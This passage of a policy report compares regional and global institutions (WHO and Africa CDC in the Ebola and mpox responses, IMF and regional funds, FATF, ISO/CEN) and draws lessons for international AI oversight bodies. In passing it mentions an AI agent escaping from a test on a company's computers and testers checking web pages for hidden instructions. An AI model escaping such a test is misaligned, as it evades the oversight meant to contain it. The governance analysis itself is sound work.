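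The WHO defends its record by distinguishing its practical response from a formal declaration, and it had sent 112 experts to the region by 5 May. KFF's *WHO Denies Accusations It Delayed Declaring Ebola A Public Health Emergency* reports that a spokeswoman called the charge of political delay "categorically untrue". Briand maintained that a declaration could ruin a poor country's economy, and the restrictions that many governments later imposed show that she had reason to worry. But Chan could have raised the alarm more quietly by convening the Emergency Committee earlier. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that she had convened it nine times over MERS without ever declaring an emergency. Those meetings kept MERS on governments' agendas and produced advice for them. The committee did not meet about Ebola until August.

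### Money, weak health systems and bad luck

Several causes unrelated to regional autonomy also contributed to the delay. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, the Africa office had fewer than ten people to handle outbreaks and emergencies in the whole region. The WHO's outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013. Fixed dues from member states supplied less than a quarter of the WHO's budget, and donors earmarked most of the rest for their own purposes, which left no core fund for emergencies. The same staff were also needed for polio and MERS. A fully centralised WHO with this budget would also have been short of staff.

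National weaknesses probably explain more of what happened in the first few months. The three countries had poor surveillance, families hid sick relatives, and traditional burials spread the virus. Guinea's health ministry reported only confirmed cases, and one WHO expert suspected it was trying to reassure foreigners working in the mines. International bodies cannot easily detect an epidemic when the government they rely on for information misses it or will not report it.

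Specialists also misjudged the disease. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and had died out in remote areas. Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, said that many of the best minds in public health would have thought in July that they could handle this one. WHO officials also still remembered being criticized for declaring an emergency over swine flu in 2009.

None of this accounts well for the 65 days after 4 June. The WHO needed no large budget to convene a committee, and its staff in Africa had enough information to propose an emergency. Fear of offending governments and the misjudgement better explain the delay. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. The American and British governments announced their treatment centres on 8 September, a month after the declaration, but the epidemic was also far worse by then, so it is hard to separate the declaration's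 effect from that of the rising death toll.

The panel considered creating a new emergency agency but rejected the idea. Based on recently founded bodies, it estimated that a new agency would take one to two years to set up and cost at least $100 million, plus at least $100 million a year in overheads before any programmes. It instead proposed a rule for who leads within the WHO. A regional emergency team would normally report to its regional director, but in a severe emergency it would report directly to the head of a new emergency centre, and the regional director would provide political support. Country representatives would also "step aside" for an experienced emergency manager when necessary. These changes are cheap, and staff can practise them in exercises.

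### Mpox and two declarations in two days

While the panel was writing its report, the African Union was planning its own disease-control agency. The panel wanted the WHO to coordinate the project and warned against duplication and parallel systems. The African Union launched the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in 2017, and the agency answers to African governments rather than the WHO.

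Much of what the panel had feared happened. Devex's *Can WHO and Africa CDC truly work together?* reports that countries sometimes received duplicate medical supplies and contradictory guidelines. *WHO and Africa CDC work to mend their fractured relationship* (Jerving, 2023) also describes wasted time and conflicting messages.

Both bodies had a chance to do better in 2024, when a dangerous strain of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was spreading from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbours.

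| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2024 | Africa CDC declares a continental emergency |
| 14 August 2024 | The WHO declares a global emergency |
| 6 September 2024 | The two launch a joint six-month plan |
| April 2025 | They update the plan, with $220 million still missing |
| 2 September 2025 | Africa CDC's advisers recommend keeping the continental emergency |
| 5 September 2025 | The WHO ends the global emergency |
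| 22 January 2026 | Africa CDC ends the continental emergency |

Africa CDC had never used this power before, according to Think Global Health. Its director-general, Jean Kaseya, wanted Africa to lead its own response and to avoid a repeat of the COVID-19 pandemic, when wealthier countries secured vaccines for themselves first. The declaration was therefore partly an attempt to gain the world's attention and supplies. A one-day lead does not show whether a second body detects outbreaks sooner. The episode also did not test the value of having a second body to raise the alarm, because the WHO did not hesitate this time.

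Africa CDC and WHO's joint mpox plan is the more useful evidence. Devex's *Africa CDC and WHO launch a joint continental response plan for mpox* reports that the two bodies had never before shared one coordination team, plan, budget and monitoring system in a major response. Their *Mpox Continental Response Plan 2.0* describes the team as co-led. Advisers to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2024) also recommended co-leadership, through the two bodies' existing emergency action plan. The mpox plan sorted countries into four categories, from the worst affected to those at low risk, and set priorities for each. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa, partners such as UN agencies led the workstreams that suited them best.

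The joint mpox response plan had a budget of almost $600 million for six months. ABC News' *WHO and Africa CDC launch a response plan to the mpox outbreak* reports that 55% of this, roughly $330 million, was for the response in 14 affected countries and preparation in 15 others. The other $270 million or so was for operational and technical support. The WHO led the work on shared data platforms, and the partners reviewed the figures together every week. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Mpox Response in the WHO African Region* (2025) credits these reviews with helping to reduce transmission in countries including Sierra Leone, Burundi and Angola. This is the WHO's assessment of its own work, and there is no comparable epidemic without a joint plan to check it against.

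Sharing a plan and a budget also reduces redundancy. That seems acceptable in a response on the ground, where two competing sets of instructions confuse the nurses who have to follow them. The loss would be harder to justify in detecting outbreaks, so the two bodies should keep some separate sources of information for that work.

Shared data platforms could not make up for missing tests. At one stage laboratories were testing fewer than a quarter of suspected mpox cases, which Kaseya blamed on the loss of foreign aid. During 2025 suspected cases fell by 40% and confirmed cases by 60%, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Declares End to Mpox As Continental Health Emergency* (2026). The ratio of confirmed to suspected cases therefore fell by a third. A smaller share of people with symptoms may have had mpox, or laboratories may have tested a smaller share of them.

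Money was a recurring problem for Africa CDC. Devex's *Africa CDC's growing pains* reports questions about how the agency was spending a $100 million World Bank grant, including an adviser's complaint about "immense amounts of funds for travel and meetings". Africa CDC said it was improving its spending. The article also cites a donor report that listed 33 of the agency's 43 grants as expired or due to expire by the end of the year. The agency disputes these figures and says its grants total $150 million, not $99 million.

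The two emergency declarations ended four and a half months apart. CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* reports that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought the most affected countries could now sustain their response. Africa CDC's advisers wanted to keep the emergency in place to preserve political will, raise money and keep countries alert (Africa CDC, 2025). Those are reasonable aims, but they make a declaration harder to interpret. From September to January, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was under a continental emergency but not a global one, and the difference reflected what each body used its declaration for at least as much as any disagreement about the virus. A single severity scale, with a separate mechanism for raising funds, would avoid this.

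### The United States leaves the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Jetschke and Standaert, in *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, report that the stated reason was excessive WHO interference in national health policy. A decade earlier, Hanrieder had remarked that the WHO's regional structure had never faced its hardest test, a coalition of major powers threatening to leave unless the organisation centralised. The US withdrawal was not that test either, because a government that objects to WHO interference is unlikely to demand a stronger central organisation.

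PAHO has its own constitution, so leaving the WHO does not by itself take a country out of PAHO. This applies to Argentina, which announced its departure from the WHO in February 2025. A government that leaves the WHO but stays in PAHO can still receive warnings from its neighbours and share its own. PAHO's secretariat also serves as the WHO's office for the Americas, so staff who work for both bodies can still pass information between that government and the WHO. But the government loses its vote on the WHO's global rules and budget, which PAHO membership does not replace.

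American specialists kept working with the WHO for months after Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it. Between April and June 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was still taking part in weekly mpox reviews with the WHO and Africa CDC. The United States was still formally a WHO member then, so these meetings do not prove that cooperation continued after it left.

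The loss of American money was harder to work around. Early in 2025 the US administration froze the funds of USAID, the aid agency through which the country had supported the fight against mpox. CIDRAP's *US funding pause impedes mpox response in DR Congo* reports that Africa CDC's mpox manager, Ngashi Ngongo, did not know whether the work would qualify for a humanitarian exemption. The freeze was separate from the decision to leave the WHO, and armed conflict around the city of Goma was also disrupting laboratories, so neither decision accounts for all the damage. When the WHO and Africa CDC updated their mpox plan in April, the WHO named aid cuts among the main difficulties and put the funding gap at $220 million, according to CIDRAP's *WHO, Africa CDC update mpox strategy amid progress in outbreak countries*.

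Africa CDC could continue to coordinate, review data and keep its emergency declaration in force, but it could not replace the United States as a donor. US aid was a common cause of failure because every body in the response relied on the laboratories and clinics that the aid supported. A regional body funded by fixed dues from its members would do better, if they can afford to pay them.

### Offices inside an organisation and agencies outside it

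The WHO's Africa office, PAHO and Africa CDC have very different legal structures and very different weaknesses, though people often speak of them as the same kind of institution.

| | WHO Africa office | PAHO | Africa CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of the WHO | Separate organisation that doubles as a WHO office | Agency of the African Union |
| If Geneva hesitates over an alarm | Can propose a global emergency | Can propose a global emergency and warn its own members | Can declare a continental emergency |
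| If a state leaves the WHO | Loses the state as a member | Can keep the state as a member | Keeps the state as a member |
| Characteristic weakness | Can block warnings, and Geneva struggles to replace its leaders | Its autonomy encourages other regions to demand the same | Can duplicate or contradict the WHO |

For raising an alarm, an independent agency is clearly better in principle than a regional office, because it gives a warning a second route instead of adding a step to the existing one. If Africa CDC had existed in June 2014 with its present powers, the staff who wanted an emergency declared could have taken their warning there instead.

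Kaseya consulted African leaders before he declared the mpox emergency. In 2014 those leaders would have included presidents who feared for their countries' mines, trade and pilgrims' access to Mecca, and they might have resisted a declaration. An agency that answers to a region's governments is less exposed to pressure from outside the region but more exposed to pressure from within it. Two bodies would therefore be most useful together if they faced pressure from different governments, just as two testers are most useful when they have different blind spots.

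Regional offices have an advantage in the response itself because one organisation can in principle give one set of instructions. The panel's rule for switching reporting lines also requires no treaty between rival organisations, whereas Africa CDC and the WHO took about seven years to reach a comparable arrangement.

### What carries over to AI

The founding of the WHO may be the part of this history that applies best to AI. The bureau in Washington existed first, its members arrived as a bloc, and the WHO had to accept the bureau's terms. The EU AI Office would enter negotiations over a global AI body in a similar position, with legal powers that the new body would lack. Other regions would probably ask for whatever autonomy Europe kept. The WHO's members have been trying since 1956 to change who appoints the heads of regional offices, who can dismiss them, and who takes over in an emergency,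 so governments should settle these questions for an AI body at the start.

Reporting rules need some changes before AI bodies copy them. A deadline that runs from an official assessment gives a developer a reason not to assess. Starting the deadline at the first credible sign of a fault would be safer, even if it produces more false alarms. Developers also have the same motive as Guinea's government to keep quiet, since customers may abandon a model after a frightening report. A public step between silence and full alarm, like the Emergency Committee's meetings on MERS, might partly remedy this. Like Doctors Without Borders in 2014, the researcher who found the password fault also needs a way to reach the public without going through the body whose performance is in question.

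Epidemics and AI failures differ more in who controls the information. In an epidemic, the affected country has the patients, samples and death records, and outside doctors can sometimes examine them directly. When an AI model is faulty, the developer holds most of the evidence about the cause, so Guinea's counterpart is a company in California or Hangzhou rather than the country where people first notice the harm.

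Failures may be easier to repair in AI than in public health. Health workers had to find and treat Ebola patients village by village, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once. If the model's weights are public, the developer loses that option, and containment depends on thousands of separate users.

Above all, an outbreak starts in one place. Ebola was in Guinea for months before it reached Lagos, so a competent regional office near the first cases could have given the rest of the world time to prepare. Some AI accidents also start in one place, such as when an agent escapes from a test on one company's computers. But a model sold online becomes available in Conakry, Bridgetown and Paris on the same day. No region can then warn the others in advance, so the time to prepare has to come from testing before release.

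## What the IMF and regional financial bodies show

A currency crisis can spread faster than an epidemic because investors can sell several countries' currencies on the same day. A fault in an AI model used worldwide could similarly affect many countries at once. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 members, lends to governments in a currency crisis, and several regions have set up their own funds alongside it. The main Asian fund has never made a loan. In Europe, regional and global lenders worked together and made some of the same mistakes.

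### Why governments borrow from the IMF, and why some would rather not

A country that owes debts in dollars, or imports more than it can pay for, can run out of foreign currency. *The Global Financial Safety Net* (IMF, 2025) describes four sources of help: the country's own reserves, currency swaps with another central bank, a regional fund and the IMF. The IMF lends when private investors have stopped. In return it asks for reforms that should enable the country to repay, and its approval is meant to bring other lenders back. Between 2020 and 2023, 83 countries took its emergency loans and 96 entered full programmes.

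Many governments still delay asking for help. Some fear that a request will frighten investors into withdrawing their money, which would cause the crisis they want to avoid. Others fear that the required reforms will lose them support at home, and some governments of large emerging economies want to look self-reliant.

The 1997 crisis gave Asian governments a further reason to want a regional framework. Han (2023) reports in *The CMI and CMIM* that policymakers in the region believed such a framework could have averted the crisis or ended it sooner, and that it would have taken more account of each country's circumstances. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund during the crisis, but the IMF and the US Treasury quickly blocked the idea (RSIS, 2011), so nobody knows whether such a fund would have done better.

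### A regional fund tied to the global one

In May 2000, in the Thai city of Chiang Mai, the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed with China, Japan and South Korea (together "ASEAN+3") on a more modest plan to build a network of currency swaps. In a swap, one central bank exchanges its own currency for dollars and reverses the exchange later. The network grew to 16 agreements worth $90 billion on paper, though GlobalCapital's *Chiang Mai* put the realistic figure at about $60 billion.

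A single agreement replaced the separate swaps in 2010. It began with $120 billion and doubled to $240 billion in 2014, according to ADB's *Money and Finance*. Each central bank keeps the reserves it has pledged until the members approve a request.

Most of what a member can borrow also depends on the IMF. Each member can borrow only part of its maximum without an IMF programme. For the rest, it needs a programme that already exists or is about to begin. The untied share, which is available without a programme, was 20% in 2010 and rose to 30% in 2014. It has been 40% since 2021, as TopNews Philippines' *CMIM comes into force* reports. The 2021 rules also cut the maximum length of untied loans from three years to two.

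The Philippines has pledged $9.104 billion and may borrow up to $22.76 billion, according to The Philippine Star's *ASEAN+3 emergency financing facility takes effect* (2026). Without the IMF, it can borrow only 40 per cent of that maximum, or $9.104 billion, which is the same amount it has promised to lend to others.

A second restriction is that the untied share is available only if the country's whole need stays below the 40% threshold, according to a policy paper from the fund's research office, AMRO (2026). If the Philippines needed $9 billion, it could request the full amount without the IMF, but if it needed $12 billion, it would have to go to the IMF first.

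This was reasonable, because the fund started without its own system for setting conditions and lenders wanted some assurance that borrowers would repay. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), created in 2011, was meant to supply the missing expertise. In *Institutionalizing Financial Cooperation in East Asia*, Kring and Grimes say the fund needs an independent office that can monitor economies and design loans before it can stop being subordinate to IMF decisions.

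A regional AI body would be in the same position if it could restrict a model only after the global body had confirmed the danger. Letting it act alone would help only if its own evaluators could judge the danger.

### Why nobody has drawn on it

No member has used the fund since 2010, even during the pandemic. AMRO attributes this partly to the region's economic strength and partly to other help being available. A 2012 critique on VoxEU had already described the initiative as designed not to be used.

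There is some evidence for both explanations. During the global financial crisis, South Korea borrowed from the US Federal Reserve and did not use the regional arrangement, according to East Asia Forum's *Monetary integration in ASEAN+3* (2012). The Federal Reserve can create new dollars, whereas a regional fund can only move existing ones between its members. Use of the Federal Reserve's swap lines peaked at more than $500 billion in that crisis and at more than $400 billion in spring 2020. But it offers swap lines to few countries, so they cannot explain why smaller Asian economies did not use the regional arrangement either.

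The link to the IMF probably also discourages borrowers, since a country that fears the stigma of an IMF programme has reason to avoid a fund that requires one. Mühlich, Zucker-Marques and Fritz argue in *Geopolitics on the Rise, IMF on the Decline* that independence from the IMF would make borrowing less politically damaging and the unused money more attractive.

The pandemic suggests that the link to IMF programmes is not the only reason regional funds go unused. In 2020 the euro area's rescue fund and the Latin American Reserve Fund both opened special credit lines that did not require an IMF programme, and no member drew on those either. Central banks and governments in rich countries had put so much money into the world economy that many countries never needed to borrow.

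So the fund's record doesn't show whether the backup would work or fail on first use. AI bodies will have the same difficulty. If no one has invoked a takeover rule in ten years, it may be a good rule that wasn't needed, or officials may be too embarrassed to invoke it.

Another weakness of a regional fund is that it works best when only one member is in trouble. If a shock hits the whole region, no member wants to lend because all of them want to borrow. This is a common-cause failure of the kind discussed earlier, and changing the fund's link to the IMF would not fix it. A shared pool of AI evaluators has the same weakness, since it would be overstretched if every member needed it at once.

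### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

ASEAN+3 has tried to make its fund lend faster. The new Rapid Financing Facility covers sudden shocks such as natural disasters and pandemics, and borrowers do not have to qualify in advance or accept conditions afterwards. A member can borrow 20% of its maximum through the facility without an IMF programme, or 50% with one. For the Philippines, these limits are about $4.6 billion and $11.4 billion. The larger loan therefore still comes with the IMF's conditions, even though the facility adds none.

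The facility took thirty months to set up. Ministers decided on it in May 2024 and had the amended text a year later, according to 오, in *'재해·팬데믹' 때 신속 자금지원…아세안+3 금융안전망 강화*. All 27 participating institutions then had to sign, and the last did so on 4 November 2026. The agreement took effect seven days later, as The Korea Times' *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect* (2026) reports. If an AI body needed 27 signatures to change its emergency procedure, developers would have replaced the models it was preparing for by the time the change took effect. Governments could avoid this delay by fixing the limits of the procedure in the treaty and letting technical staff amend the rest.

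The members are also discussing whether to pay money into the fund in advance, so that a borrower would not depend on promises. At their May 2026 meeting, they endorsed a road map for this with a "flexible timeline" (ASEAN+3, 2026). By then they had agreed on three of the four principles for the new legal entity. Starting in 2027, they will review every three years whether the region is ready for a larger untied share.

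The test runs may be the most useful part of the programme. Members have rehearsed requests, decisions and transfers every year since 2013. The 2025 exercise was the first to include the rapid facility, according to AMRO's *Regional Resilience* (2026), and ministers planned another for later in 2026 that would transfer real money through the untied portion. Rehearsals can reveal a wrong account number or an official who has no authority to sign, but they can't show whether a government would be too afraid to ask for a loan in a real crisis. AI bodies could test for equivalent procedural faults just as cheaply.

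### Three lenders in the euro crisis

Europe handled its crisis in nearly the opposite way. When Greece asked for help in April 2010, the IMF joined the European Commission and the European Central Bank in a group that became known as the "troika". The three negotiated together with each government. The IMF approved its first Greek loan on 9 May. IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) sets out who supplied the money:

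| Programme | From the IMF | From European partners | IMF share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2010 | €30 billion | €80 billion | 27% |
| Ireland, 2010 | €22.5 billion | €45 billion | 26.5% (Ireland added €17.5 billion itself) |
| Portugal, 2011 | €26 billion | €52 billion | 33% |
| Greece, 2012 | €28 billion | €144.7 billion | 16% |
| Cyprus, 2013 | €1 billion | €9 billion | 10% |

Europe involved the IMF even though it had more than enough money to do without it. The political economist C. Randall Henning explains in *Tangled Governance* (2017) that the creditor governments, Germany above all, doubted that the Commission would be strict enough with the borrowers. They wanted an outside institution with experience of crisis lending to monitor the Commission. On Henning's account, governments created this overlap deliberately. It gave them several sources of advice and some control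 over each institution, and they settled the resulting disputes among themselves.

The evaluation office found that the troika was usually an efficient way to negotiate with the borrowing governments, but concluded that the IMF had lost its usual agility in responding to crises. Because the Commission negotiated on behalf of the euro area's finance ministers, IMF economists may have been under political pressure from an early stage.

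Debt relief was the hardest test. Under its 2002 rules, the IMF could make an exceptionally large loan only if the country's debt was sustainable with high probability. Greece's debt did not meet that standard, but the board added an exception to the rule and lent anyway, without first asking private creditors to accept losses, largely because it feared the crisis would spread. The broadcaster VOA quotes the evaluation as finding that the IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, chose to accept a decision European policymakers had already reached, although some of his senior staff thought the debt unsustainable. The IMF abolished the exception in January 2016.

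The lenders were also poor at catching each other's errors. The programmes for Greece and Portugal relied on growth forecasts that were far too optimistic. The evaluators think that realistic forecasts might have persuaded the Europeans to lend more on easier terms. Before the crisis, the IMF also shared the widespread belief that Europe was different and that money could not suddenly stop flowing between euro countries. Three institutions examined the same economies, but they did not provide independent views on this point. In 2015 the IMF disagreed openly, arguing that Greece needed debt relief, and it put no money into the third Greek programme, five years after the first.

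This evidence does not prove that one lender would have done better. Henning's book and the evaluation both study a few cases closely, and there was no comparable crisis in which Europe or the IMF lent alone. The programs in Ireland and Portugal went much more smoothly under the same three lenders, so the troika cannot account for everything that went wrong in Greece. The evaluators also judged only the IMF's decisions, and they complained that staff had prepared some sensitive documents outside the regular channels.

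For joint tests of AI models, the main lesson of the troika is that partners can agree too early. A developer benefits from receiving one set of questions instead of three. But if the EU AI Office and a global body negotiate a common verdict from the start, the weaker body may give way before outsiders hear its doubts. Each could instead write down its own conclusion before the negotiation and publish it afterwards.

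The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Chairman's Summing Up* reports that the IMF's board broadly endorsed the evaluation's recommendations, with some caveats. One recommendation was to establish a policy on cooperation with regional funds. Nine years later, IMF staff still described coordination between the layers of the safety net as largely informal and ad hoc.

### A small regional fund that lends

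The Latin American Reserve Fund, which began in 1978 as a fund for the Andean countries, is tiny by comparison but has lent repeatedly. The IMF's figures allow a rough comparison of four regional funds:

| Fund | Lending capacity in 2025 | Most lent in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| European Stability Mechanism, with its predecessor | $785.1 billion | $215.5 billion |
| Chiang Mai fund | $240 billion (pledged) | None |
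| Latin American Reserve Fund | $10.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Arab Monetary Fund | $4.1 billion | $0.9 billion |

The Latin American fund's members have already paid in capital, and they can borrow without an IMF programme. The Chiang Mai fund lacks both features for most of its money, which may explain the difference between the two funds. Four funds are too few to confirm this, and they differ in many other ways, including how often their members get into financial trouble.

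The fund also cannot replace the IMF. Colombia, one of its members, had a large IMF credit line during the pandemic and drew about a third of it in 2020. A fund with $10 billion can help a small economy through a bad year but could not support a large one through a severe crisis. Similarly, a small regional AI body might quickly and frequently reproduce faults that AI systems show in local languages and public services, and leave the expensive tests of raw capability to a larger institution.

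### Whether a second lender weakens the first

A government that can borrow elsewhere can press the IMF for easier terms. The political scientist Richard Clark tested this in *Bargain Down or Shop Around?* (2022) by comparing the conditions of IMF programmes for countries with and without another emergency lender. Countries with an alternative tended to get lighter conditions.

This is the best statistical evidence of forum shopping among lenders, but it cannot fully establish the cause because governments do not join regional funds at random. A country with friendly, wealthy neighbours may get gentler treatment from the IMF because of them, whether or not it belongs to a fund. A statistical comparison can adjust for measured differences between countries, but probably not for all the differences that matter. The finding also leaves open whether lighter conditions are bad, since the reforms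 a government avoids may be either necessary or pointless.

For AI, the danger depends on whether one body's approval can replace another's. A developer that needs only one certificate to sell worldwide will go to the most lenient certifier. If Europe accepts only its own AI Office's decision, approval from a lenient tester elsewhere won't let the developer sell there. Governments can therefore accept one another's test results more safely if each still makes its own final decision.

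Other research examines which countries have a second lender. Mühlich and colleagues counted 66 regional lending agreements between 2020 and 2025, worth nearly $55 billion. Over the same period the IMF made 241 conditional agreements worth $190 billion and 137 unconditional ones worth $273 billion. On paper, regional lenders accounted for about a tenth of the total. But 29 of the 66 regional agreements came from an EU scheme for neighbouring countries, and about half of the regional money went to Ukraine under that scheme. The EU was helping non-members, which is quite different from members insuring each other. The IMF's total overstates what countries borrowed, because most of its unconditional credit was made available to nine countries, and only two of them drew on it.

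The way researchers measure access to emergency finance changes which countries seem worst off. Mühlich and colleagues find that rich countries have the most access as a share of national income. The IMF instead compares access with what each country owes abroad, and leaves out the few countries with almost unlimited access. By that measure, the poorest countries have the most access, mainly because they have borrowed little from foreigners.

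Both sources agree that poor countries rely heavily on the IMF. T20 South Africa's *Crisis Recovery for All* (2025), written for a network of think tanks that advises the G20, links part of this reliance to central bank swaps, because the few banks that offer them choose partners according to their own national interest. It also calls Africa a "blind spot" in coverage. African leaders endorsed a regional stability fund in February 2025.

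These counts show who could borrow, but not how much harm the gaps cause. Poor countries may also lack a second lender because they are risky to lend to, in which case a fund made up only of such countries would have trouble raising money. Still, the pattern should worry anyone planning regional AI bodies. Regions tend to build a backup once they have the money and experts, so backups are concentrated in places like Europe while the poorest countries still depend on the global body.

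### One method and nine regional bodies

The fight against money laundering is a closer model for AI evaluation than emergency loans are. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets the global standard in 40 recommendations. Only about 40 governments and organisations belong to it directly. Nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, bring in most of the others, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standard.

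They all use the same assessment method. A team of officials from other countries studies the laws of the country under review, visits it, and interviews its police, regulators and banks. The team grades the country on each recommendation, mostly by checking whether the right laws and powers exist. It then grades 11 outcomes to judge whether the system works in practice, for instance whether investigations lead to convictions. The members of the regional body debate the draft and adopt the report.

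Other institutions check the report for consistency. Outside reviewers comment on the draft, and after its adoption the FATF, the other regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank can object that the assessors misapplied the method or graded too generously. A serious objection delays publication until the bodies resolve it. This review takes far fewer resources than a second visit and makes it harder for a regional body to grade its own members leniently, but it cannot recover evidence that the assessors never collected.

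The quality of assessments remains uneven. Regional bodies rely on small secretariats and experts lent by their members, and regions with few trained officials struggle to fill a team. Countries also know that a neighbour they assess this year may assess them later. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter argued in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) that the assessments lacked good data on how much laundering takes place, so a favourable grade was weak evidence that a country had less of it.

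This complaint leads to the main objection to copying the FATF for AI, which is that if every region tests models with the same method, they will all miss the dangers that method fails to detect. If the shared method caused half of the misses at the rates assumed earlier, even nine bodies together would miss at least 10% of dangers.

Until 2013, FATF assessments concentrated on laws and formal powers, so a country could score well while convicting hardly anyone, whichever regional body assessed it. Then the FATF added the separate grades for effectiveness, and the whole network began to check whether the laws produced results. A common method can spread a flaw to every region, but it can also spread the correction if somebody notices the problem.

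Someone is more likely to notice such a fault if testers have time to work outside the common method. AI bodies could agree on a shared core of tests to make their results comparable, and have each regional body devote perhaps a fifth of its effort to tests of its own design. If the laboratory in Nairobi then found the password fault with a test written in Swahili, the others could add that test to the core. They would need to do so faster than the FATF, whose assessment rounds take years, because a developer may change a model several times before one such report is finished.

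## What international and regional standards bodies show

Regional bodies that want to share a core set of AI tests must first write the tests down as a technical standard. *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024) defines a standard as guidance that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. European and international bodies have divided this work between them since 1991, under a rule on which side leads, which they mostly follow. For AI, the European bodies decided to write several key standards alone and missed their deadlines by more than a year. A more serious failure occurred in the management of internet addresses. When Africa's address registry broke down, none of the four other regional registries could take its place.

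### Why two standards cost more than two assessments

An international standard usually begins with a proposal for new work. If enough national standards bodies support it, a committee of experts writes a draft. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the enquiry. The committee deals with the comments, and in most cases there is a second vote before publication. The choice of verbs matters because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. If a standard says that testers shall look for hidden instructions in web pages and should look for them in images, a laboratory can skip the images and still comply.

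In the EU, some standards also have a legal effect. The European Commission requests these *harmonised* standards, checks them against the law and cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that it obeys the corresponding part of the law unless they can prove otherwise.

Regulators can check a product's assessment by ordering a second one, and they can limit this to products they have doubts about. If Europe and the rest of the world have different standards, every product sold in both markets needs a second assessment. Suppose companies sell 500 AI products in Europe and elsewhere, and one assessment takes 20 working days. Reassessing the most doubtful tenth takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 days, while assessing all 500 against a second standard takes 10,000 days. The second result is also a poor check on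 the first, because the two standards measure different things.

Companies must also work out how the standards relate to each other. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a current example from cybersecurity, where three documents overlap: an international standard, a European baseline and a draft written for the AI Act. According to the paper, a provider that follows the international standard abroad and the AI Act standard in Europe has to match their requirements itself, and no authority confirms that it has done so correctly. Every provider therefore repeats the same work, and some will get it wrong.

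### Who leads under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

Two pairs of organisations try to prevent this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects globally, and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is its European counterpart. For electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is the global body and CENELEC is the European one.

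ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), the agreement's guidelines have ISO lead by default when both organisations want the same standard. CEN can lead only if it justifies this and a simple majority of the participating ISO members from outside CEN, the countries that would have the least say in a European committee, agree.

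When ISO and CEN develop a standard together, the committee leading the work writes the draft under its own rules. The other organisation's committee receives early versions, comments on them and may send up to four observers. The members of both organisations then vote in parallel on the same text. The enquiry takes up to eight weeks for translation and 12 for voting, and a final vote takes another eight. If both sides approve, ISO and CEN publish identical standards. If one side rejects the text, the two organisations consult on what to do next, according to KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*. Either can eventually proceed alone.

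CENELEC and the IEC have had similar arrangements since 1991, most recently the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. CEN-CENELEC reports that 80% of CENELEC's standards are identical to IEC publications or based on them.

The share is much lower for CEN. About 35% of its standards are identical to ISO's, 65% are purely European, and only 0.17% are modified versions of ISO texts. The low share of modified versions is encouraging, because slightly altered copies are the duplicates that confuse companies most. In 2025, 476 of CEN's 1,135 new publications (42%) came through the Vienna Agreement. About a quarter of ISO's publications that year involved CEN.

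Only 28.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN has offered for citation in support of EU law are identical to or based on ISO texts, and the rest have no relation to ISO. This is partly because the EU does not regulate every product that ISO covers. Legal checks also complicate joint work. If an assessor finds that a joint draft does not meet the requirements of EU law, CEN and ISO can suspend the final vote for up to 12 weeks. They may then revise the draft, drop the link to EU law, separate their projects or abandon the standard.

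The agreements show that a lead rule can last for decades without a higher body to enforce it. They do not show that joint work is faster, because nobody can observe how long the same standards would have taken without it. The rule has an exception for urgency. ISO's *FAQs on the Vienna Agreement* lists, among the cases suited to work in CEN, standards that the EU needs urgently but that have a lower priority internationally. ISO's other members can still comment and vote if an ISO committee requests it. An agreement between AI bodies could copy this exception, so that a region facing an immediate danger would not have to wait for the rest of the world to share its priorities.

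### The advantage of one coordinated voice

Europe gains more from this system than its number of votes would suggest. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who shapes the standards of ISO and the IEC, which together produce about 85% of all international product standards. Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in several US and European industries about international standard-setting, including how early the firms learned of new proposals and how well they could influence them.

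European firms were better placed on both counts. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how standard-setting is organised at home. Each European country has one main standards body, and these bodies coordinate through CEN and CENELEC. Companies hear about international proposals through this hierarchy and can pass objections back up through it. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write standards, often in competition, and the national institute that represents the country at ISO has little control over them. American firms therefore tended to hear about proposals later and arrive with less agreement among themselves.

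The book also covers the International Accounting Standards Board, where the positions were reversed. The United States had a single strong accounting body, Europe had a collection of national ones, and American firms had the advantage. This makes it less likely that Europe's advantage elsewhere came from having more countries, each with its own vote. Economic power cannot easily explain both results either, since the same two economies were involved. However, firms' reports of their own influence are an imperfect measure of it, and two regions are a small sample.

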